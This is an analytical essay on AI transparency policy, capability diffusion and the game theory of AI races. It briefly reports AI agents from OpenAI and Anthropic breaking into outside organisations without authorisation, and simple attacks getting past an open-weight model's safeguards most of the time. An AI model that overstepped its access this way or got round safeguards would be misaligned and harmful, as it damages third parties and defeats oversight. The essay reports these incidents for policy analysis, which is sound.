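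*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked into outside organisations. One case is the Hugging Face break-in, and in the other an Anthropic model got into three organisations without permission. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed in October, without naming any company, that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring.

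These cases may show how far the Act reaches. It exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this places the incidents beyond the AI Office's powers. If they are right, the Commission can demand documents about a finished product but not about the test in which its predecessor broke into another company's computers. But the exemption can't cover everything before release, because the Act also requires companies to give notice of a model that is still in development. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading information also risks a fine from the Commission.

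Incident reports and internal-use assessments filed under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must begin producing summaries of incidents, with names removed, in January 2027. Until then, the public can read the frameworks and model reports but cannot learn from the state how many incidents companies have reported. New York's equivalent summaries begin a year later.

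### The federal government's request

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June 2026, after pulling an earlier version over fears that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a particular model has reached that threshold, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

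Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. News reports generally described this as 30 days before wider release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* more precisely places the period before release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public could therefore wait much longer. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government helps choose the partners.

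The order is explicitly voluntary and does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also promises to protect companies' confidential information and intellectual property, which addresses some of the fears developers had expressed about warning governments. Even so, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and said the framework could lead to more substantial federal oversight.

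Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, laws that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues from these events that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

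That conclusion is plausible, but two cases are weak evidence for it. OpenAI may have agreed with the government about the risk. Still, a company deciding in July whether to volunteer a model knew the government could take a product off the market within days. That makes it hard to tell a request from a requirement, whatever the wording of the order.

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The administration finalised it in August but did not publish it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

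The next agreement was a public set of voluntary commitments, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the title used in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its four points concentrate on internal controls and independent audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also mentions oversight by company boards.

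Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Cotra's objection to evaluators who publish only a verdict also applies to the audits.

### Should the rule itself be secret?

There are good security reasons to keep parts of the federal framework secret. A published test of hacking skill would show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Secrecy also makes the tests easier to change. Models' abilities can grow a lot in a few months, and the tests would lag behind if officials had to publish and defend every revision. Companies may also share more information if they expect only the government to see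 it.

The objection is that people outside the government cannot hold it to a rule they cannot read. Customers and the public can't tell whether officials apply the same threshold to every company, respect the 30-day limit or use the access only for security. The worry is practical, since ENISA lost its access to Mythos as a result of the June withdrawal. Anyone who wanted to challenge such a decision would first have to find out the criteria.

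An unpublished rule also favours large incumbents. OpenAI and Anthropic can learn how the framework works by taking part in it, and they can afford staff with security clearances. A new company and its investors have to guess whether its model will qualify and how long a review might delay its first product. If the government helps choose the trusted partners, it also influences which businesses get a head start with each new model.

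Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to the tests, not the procedure. A tax authority publishes its tax rates so that people can comply, but it keeps secret the formula it uses to pick returns for audit because people could use it to cheat. The administration could publish which kinds of model the review covers, how long it lasts, who sees the results and how a company can appeal, while keeping the test questions classified. Even a general description of the threshold would give attackers little information beyond what Anthropic had already announced about Mythos Preview. California requires companies to describe and justify what they redact, and the federal government could reasonably meet the same standard.

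### Proposals for a federal law

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, which covers AI policy. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined similar legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

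| Proposal | How the government would learn about a model | What it could do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations | Block a dangerous model | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations, with a decision before release | Refuse approval for an advanced model | Officials could delay useful products |
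| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluations, and government evaluators inside companies | Block a dangerous model or limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
| Amodei's proposals | Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies | Block risky training | They could entrench the largest companies |

The proposals differ most in how much they rely on what a company chooses to report. Kolt and colleagues warned about the incentive to test less, which is stronger if a bad result could block a release. An evaluator who works inside the company can see what tests it ran and which results it left out. The SAFE AI Act draft and Amodei's proposals are therefore better designed to uncover bad results, although an evaluator who spends years among a company's staff may come to share their outlook.

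The MONITOR Act would require a company to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model. At present, a company can release a model unless an official finds a way to stop it, as the Commerce Department did in June. Required approval would give companies a strong incentive to disclose whatever the regulator asked for. It would also make the regulator's mistakes more harmful, because a needless refusal could keep a useful model from hospitals or from people who repair software.

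The FRONTIER Act's lack of binding standards matters less for disclosure than for safety, because a regulator can learn a lot from evaluations even when no binding standards exist. But without a fixed standard, a company cannot predict which results will lead to a block, and this recreates some of the uncertainty of the unpublished framework.

Amodei also wants companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government could enforce this only if it knew the model existed, so companies would have to disclose the model before releasing it. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed his September call for a slowdown.

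David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*. The accusation is that large companies want rules they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors cannot. Support from several big companies is consistent with this, but would also be expected if the danger were real. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt small developers from the most expensive duties. The accusation also applies to the administration's own framework, because newcomers cannot read its rules.

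None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so companies would probably have to deal with several regulators. Both state acts already let the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

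## Does publication help rivals catch up?

Much of the case for secrecy rests on the claim that what one developer publishes helps others build similar models. The record since 2019 supports part of this claim. Published details have mainly helped small, inexperienced groups. Large companies could work out most of the details themselves and seem to have gained more from learning that an approach worked.

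### Two student copies of GPT-2

While OpenAI was holding back the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, students at two universities tried to rebuild it.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced his copy of GPT-2 in June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it. Google supplied most of the computing power free through a programme for researchers. Leahy planned to release the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

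Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was much worse than the original. According to *Addendum*, his note on the results, it scored 109 on a standard test of how badly a model predicts text, while GPT-2 scored 8.6. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He blamed his training setup and his hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how far each error shifts the weights. He had guessed some details that OpenAI's paper left out. The omissions probably held him back, although he believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

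Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had more success in August. They had no experience with language models, but they started from the code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, and barely changed its hyperparameters. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reports results close to GPT-2's on most datasets. They had tried several times to get missing details from OpenAI's researchers but failed. Grover's code made up for enough of what was missing, which shows that a developer can achieve little by withholding details when another publishes similar work.

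The Brown group released its weights more than two months before OpenAI did. It argued that OpenAI's delay gave little protection because so many people could copy GPT-2, and that large models were the best tool for countering machine-written text.

Leahy decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had not convinced him. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion of his decision on the forum LessWrong, credits the decision to a later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Leahy still stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2, but he now thought that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then. One reader called the decision purely symbolic because the copy did not work well. Leahy had already argued that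 even a poor copy might save somebody computing power as a starting point for a better one.

By November, Solaiman and colleagues had accepted that obscurity would not stop motivated people, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions. Other groups had released larger models since August. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

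### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 and far more expensive to copy. Participants in a 2020 workshop guessed that leading developers had six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) later examined what happened by comparing nine models, including GPT-3 itself. Seven of the nine met his definition of "GPT-3-like".

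The workshop's guess was about right for the strongest rival, DeepMind, which had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. DeepMind kept Gopher private for another year. The Korean company Naver was the first to announce a comparable model, in 2021. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself was OPT-175B, which Meta released to approved researchers in May 2022.

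Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project. He drew on public documents, his own reasoning, and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He estimated how much time or money each kind of publication had saved, or would have saved, another developer.

| Information | Did OpenAI publish it? | Who would benefit | Estimated saving | 90% range |
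|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hyperparameters | Yes | Anyone copying GPT-3 | 8% of the computing cost, or about $440,000 | 1% to 20%, or $68,000 to $1.6 million |
| Training code | No | EleutherAI, a volunteer group | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code | No | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Training data and the code to prepare it | No | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| The news that GPT-3 existed and worked | Yes | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |

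These figures are educated guesses, as the one for hyperparameters illustrates. Cottier first guessed that finding good settings takes 35% of a project's total computing. A researcher who had trained large models told him it was perhaps 10%. He gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own:

(3 × 10% + 35%) ÷ 4 ≈ 16%

Cottier then halved the result, because a copier could have borrowed settings from other published models. The estimate therefore depends mostly on one person's answer. He also puts the time that EleutherAI saved by using GPT-3's settings at two weeks in one place and a month in another. He warns that many of his estimates span a factor of ten and that he generalised from a few similar cases.

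The estimates have wide ranges, but they suggest that publishing details matters more to weaker groups. Meta had experienced engineers and needed OpenAI's code less than a group of part-time volunteers did. EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 at full size but built a model with 20 billion parameters instead, mainly because it could not get enough chips. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for most developers was computing power, followed by expertise, neither of which a paper could supply.

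Some published details save rivals much more computing than others. The method in DeepMind's Chinchilla study cut the computing needed for a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third, which makes it the best example for those who want to withhold model details. A developer deciding what to publish should therefore consider how much computing each detail would save. A list of settings for an old model will usually save relatively little.

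### When the news is enough

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, and could have built a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Cottier thought they were delayed mainly because they had not seen how useful such a model would be, or how predictably performance would improve with size. After seeing GPT-3's results, they built their own. Among the factors that sped up development in the cases he studied, Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, ahead of donated computing power and free software.

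If that is right, a company can spread a technology without revealing how to build it. Evidence that the investment would be worthwhile is enough for a rival whose only obstacle is doubt about spending the money.

The evidence for a six-month gain is thin. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. Another researcher thought GPT-3 had moved other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, disagreed that GPT-3 had surprised specialists, but called it impressive as engineering. Cottier also compared GPT-3 with earlier trends in computing power and estimated that it had arrived 11 months earlier than those trends implied. But his estimate depended heavily on which models he included. One set of trend lines placed a model of GPT-3's scale anywhere from 9 to 75 months after GPT-3's actual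 date.

GPT-3 drew attention more through its use than through its paper. OpenAI published the paper in May 2020 without its usual blog post, and for six weeks online searches for the model stayed at 1% or 2% of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in July, when early users began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software. A developer that wants to avoid drawing attention to an ability therefore has to restrict what its users can show as well as what its researchers write.

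This counts against Christiano's claim that insiders learn little from capability results. DeepMind and Google employed some of the world's best language researchers, and GPT-3 still seems to have changed what they did. Christiano relied on this claim when he weighed the benefits of publishing against the harm of acceleration.

Part of the claim still holds if "insiders" means researchers. Turc's answer suggests that specialists already understood what larger models could do, while Irving's suggests that GPT-3 helped their organisation commit to building one. Managers allocate chips, and a competitor's striking result can persuade them when an internal memo has not. Christiano compared insiders with governments and the public, but the people who control research budgets may react to news much as outsiders do.

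Christiano's claim is more plausible for routine results than for the first sign that a new approach is promising. GPT-3 showed that an unfashionable and expensive approach worked. By 2023, when Christiano wrote, every leading company knew that larger models worked better, so they would have learned much less from a slightly higher test score.

GPT-3 is an imperfect test of whether news of a capability is enough to help rivals catch up, because OpenAI had also published most of the method. The GPT-3 paper gave the architecture and hyperparameters, and another OpenAI paper four months earlier had set out the scaling laws behind the model. Cottier's view that Google and DeepMind needed only the insight depends on his judgement that they could have worked out the rest.

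Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months sooner. He thought both delays had significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but did not estimate by how much. If he is right about what the large companies lacked, delaying an announcement hinders them more than publishing it on time without the hyperparameters.

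### Did the leading companies become more secretive?

In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would become more closed, on average, than they were then. He expected them to protect their lead and their intellectual property, avoid attention from regulators and reduce the risk of misuse. In all his case studies, the developers had published details of the architecture, training process and hyperparameters.

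Cottier's forecast proved right about model details within months, when OpenAI withheld nearly all of them for GPT-4. Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. Companies now publish more capability results, in far longer system cards than in 2022, but this doesn't count much against his forecast, which was about the release of papers, code, data and models.

He also thought it likely that at least one developer would stay within a year of the leaders and deliberately release its models, partly because smaller groups resented being shut out. Several Chinese companies have done so. He was less accurate in expecting the leaders to stay more than two years ahead of everyone else. They may be that far ahead of universities, but the companies that release the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are only months behind.

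### How far behind are open-weight models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. The research group Epoch AI does something similar with its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

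Researchers have also measured particular skills. Barry looked at hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, as did the UK's AI Security Institute in an analysis reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models have to reason about photographs of half-built furniture.

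| Measure | Source | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model on 3 December | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, average from January to May | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, August | UK AI Security Institute, via Semafor | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

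The best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models. The gap between open and closed models shows no clear sign of closing. Epoch AI had earlier put the average gap at three months, and its *Epoch Brief* (2026) described a slight widening since October 2025.

The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The measurements also start at a closed model's public release, and Raschka points out that the company may have reached the same score earlier with an unreleased model.

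An openly available equal to GPT-3 took about two years to appear. Open equals to newer leading models take months, even though the leading companies now publish much less about their methods. Secrecy may still be slowing other developers, which have far more money, better chips and more experience than they had in 2020 and might otherwise be even closer. Companies that release open-weight models also withhold some information. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

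### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely noticed reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it spent longer reasoning, but the company kept the details of the training secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

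The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Raschka counts R1 as 130 days behind OpenAI's model, which is the time between the two releases. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had trained R1, so OpenAI's secrecy kept a broadly similar method from becoming public for only about four months.

R1 matched o1 on tests but was not as useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the programming and other tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but they are right to warn against assuming that models with equal scores are equally useful. They also caution against using one set of tests to compare models from different periods, a problem that makes the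 comparison with GPT-3 less exact.

DeepSeek could have caught up in several ways. The announcement of o1 was a strong hint. Like the release of GPT-3, it showed competitors that an approach worked, and OpenAI named the general technique, reinforcement learning. A company with good engineers could then concentrate its experiments on that technique instead of dividing them among many ideas.

Independent discovery probably mattered too. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. It was already working in this direction, and might have built a similar model without any news from OpenAI. Cottier found little sign of independent discovery in the case of GPT-3, and guessed that without OpenAI's papers nobody else would have reached the same point for another six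 months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Secrecy is less useful when more companies are working on the same problem, because another company is likely to be close to the answer.

Another route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires access to the stronger model but no knowledge of how its developer built it. DeepSeek greatly improved the mathematics of much smaller models by training them on the written reasoning of its own R1 model. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. But OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it through the public interface. Ordinary answers from OpenAI's models could still have helped with earlier stages of training.

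Distillation weakens the case for hiding model details, because a rival can benefit from a product without reading anything about it. Developers can guard against distillation by limiting access, such as by hiding the model's reasoning and watching for customers who send suspiciously many questions. These limits don't stop staff from taking ideas to a competitor, as people leaving Google DeepMind may have done. Staff moves are a less likely explanation for R1, since DeepSeek has recruited mainly in China.

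### A partial test with Mythos Preview

Developers usually announce a result and release the model at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether competitors learned from the news or from the product. Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because from April 2026 competitors without access could read about its hacking abilities but had little chance to train a model on its outputs.

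Other developers caught up anyway. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, describe an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can also build complete attacks on its own. They wrote about five months after Mythos Preview was announced, close to the six months Alex Stamos had predicted. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model, but a US government testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

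Five months is no longer than the usual lag in hacking ability, so restricting access to Mythos Preview did not visibly slow its imitators. This is hard to explain if they needed to distill that particular model. It is consistent with the announcement being enough to help them catch up, but equally consistent with independent progress. Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general improvements that Z.ai was also pursuing, so Z.ai may have acquired the same skill without aiming for it. Z.ai could also have learned from Anthropic's other models, which were on sale to the public.

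To separate these causes, researchers would need to know when each company began a project, what its staff had read or heard by then, and which models supplied its training data. Companies rarely reveal any of this. Theft is even harder to rule out. Cottier found no case of anyone stealing a model like GPT-3, but a fully successful theft would have left no evidence.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Outsiders can measure how quickly competitors matched GPT-3, o1 and Mythos Preview because their developers announced them. If a company kept a new ability secret and held its lead for two years, no study of this kind could include the case until the company revealed it. The short lags of 2026 therefore show how fast abilities spread after they are announced, and may overstate how fast rivals would have found them without an announcement.

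## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make a race more dangerous?

A developer that learns how capable its rivals are may change how carefully it works, even if it learns nothing about their methods. Christiano expected better information to make developers more cautious. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, shows how it could make them less cautious. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that a race to build powerful AI is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own.

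### A race between two teams

In this model, each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone equally.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If its rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

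Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is higher by D. If the follower accepts second place, it can expect (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins and can expect about s − D. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses

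s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

| Leader's advantage (D) | Leader's safety if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety if e = 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |

With e at 0.5 and an advantage of 0.2, the follower chooses a safety level of 0.2, half the leader's. Their scores are then level, so the leader would lose if it took any more care. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Both teams would prefer a safer race, but neither can make it safer alone.

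### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case, in which capabilities are public, with two others. In the private case each team knows only its own capability, and in the third case no team knows even that. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

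| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the paper's model, having no information is always safest, but public information is safer than private information when enmity is moderate and cutting corners on safety matters a lot to who wins. The formulas therefore only partly support the abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other.

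The difference between private and public information comes from who takes risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts back on safety when it is weak, because it guesses that its rival is stronger. But a weak team usually loses, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, however strong they are. As µ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/µ², which is faster than the 1/µ decline in the chance that they are close.

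Adding teams makes a close race more likely. When e is 1, µ is 2 and capabilities are public, the chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

The safest case assumes that companies don't know their own capability. No disclosure rule could produce it, because a company that tests its models knows something about what they can do. The assumption was more reasonable in 2013, when Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that AI researchers knew what resources they had but did not know how hard AI was or which approach would work.

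### When a small lead does not decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two competing states, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

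With e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, private information was the most dangerous condition when m was below about 6, and public information was the most dangerous above that. The extra danger from openness was not necessarily large. If m is so high that the better score always wins, the earlier formulas give about a 49% chance of disaster under both private and public information.

In this model, states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, because the weaker one sees little chance of winning, but cut safety to get ahead if they are close. The incentive to cut safety is strong only if a slightly better score greatly improves the odds of winning. When luck matters more, cutting safety helps little, so even close rivals take more care. Secrecy then does more harm, because a state that suspects it is behind keeps taking risks that it would avoid if it knew the size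 of the gap.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing team may also run dangerous tests, so they let overall safety depend on both teams. This gives weak teams a reason to be more careful, since their choices matter even if they lose. But each team also receives less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer, just as countries cut pollution less when others share the benefits. The second effect was stronger. In the case without information, with e at 0.9, each team's safety falls by up to 45% when the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's.

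In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager concluded that policymakers should worry more about the leading developers if developers that lose the race can also cause disasters. They suggested sharing safety knowledge with the leader as one remedy. They also warned readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

### Bluffs and warnings

In both models, capabilities are either hidden or known accurately, but real competitors can exaggerate. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." He hoped the United States would give up, but the US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the country began building missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

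Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a case in which credible openness might have prevented a race. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning that it was ahead.

A truthful safety warning can also reveal how far a developer has got. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous ability and decides whether to publish it. The warning lets other people protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced projects produce such findings more often. The rival weighs the confirmed danger against the value of catching up.

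Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they report evidence of danger less often. In Ding's numerical example, among laboratories with such evidence, 18% of the advanced ones report it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings, but the warnings still slightly reduce the risk of an accident. A larger reward for reporting produces more warnings, but the rival then always speeds up and the overall risk rises.

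When laboratories can also warn defenders through a confidential channel, some advanced laboratories do so, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in risk is more than six times as large. Ding chose these figures for illustration and assumed that the channel never leaks. That assumption is hard to rely on after the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. The result still supports telling the people who can fix a problem before telling competitors.

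Ding also shows that if a laboratory issues voluntary warnings only to prevent an accident, the warnings must reduce risk, because otherwise the laboratory would not accept the competitive disadvantage. This argument does not hold if the laboratory also gains publicity. Anthropic gained a great deal of publicity from Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

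### Agreements to slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once. Real companies can watch one another over time and respond, which makes openness more valuable. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

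In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. Each company may keep to the safe speed if it expects its rival to race as soon as the rival sees a violation.

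Secrecy weakens this threat. If a new model stays hidden for a period L before its release, a company that secretly races can build up a lead of

L × (1 − g)

before its rival responds. With a delay of six months and a safe speed half the maximum, the lead is worth three months of development at top speed. The effect depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the risk of disaster is low, the companies cannot keep to the safe speed, however quickly they see each other's progress.
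- If the risk is moderate, they can do so only when the delay is short enough.
- If the risk is high, they can do so with any delay.

Racing also remains possible in all three cases, so openness allows restraint but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as those from METR, could shorten the delay.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, gives a reason for caution. In its model, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that its rival might never stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, both can keep racing until disaster strikes. Speeding up the news enough helps, but when the companies trust each other only moderately, a smaller speedup can make things worse because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

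It matters here whether a competitor has slowed down. The training dates and computing power on Belfield's list would show this better than a mathematics test score would. A developer could therefore support an agreement while keeping many of its capability results private.

Governments can also change the incentives. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that mergers, regulation of resources, binding commitments and cautious public projects could each improve the outcome in some circumstances. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the trailing country agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side gains by keeping its promise.

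Competition can also slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that a company may delay its own product to learn from a rival's experience. Detailed reports of what went wrong at other companies would help such a company, and it might wait longer if it expected to receive them.

### How rivals have reacted

People playing a simplified race behave partly as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players took more risks when they fell behind or when their rivals did so, and fewer when the greatest possible risk to themselves was high. The experiment is better evidence about human impulses than about how a company's board would decide.

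OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the clearest recent case of a developer reacting to news of a rival. According to the paper, the company heard a rumour on 1 September that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, and began its own attempt on all the open ones that day. About 88 hours after launching the first AI agents, it had solved the problem of whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down.

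The rumour was wrong. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem about a simpler set of equations. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof. If the result had been public, OpenAI would have seen that it was a smaller achievement than the one it thought it was chasing, so in this case secrecy led the company to overestimate its rivals.

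It is hard to say how much the rumour mattered, because OpenAI also wanted to test a much stronger internal model, and Buckmaster told Scientific American that the company already had a team working on the problem. OpenAI says it kept its usual strict safeguards throughout. The episode shows that news can redirect a large research effort within a day, but it gives no evidence that OpenAI took less care.

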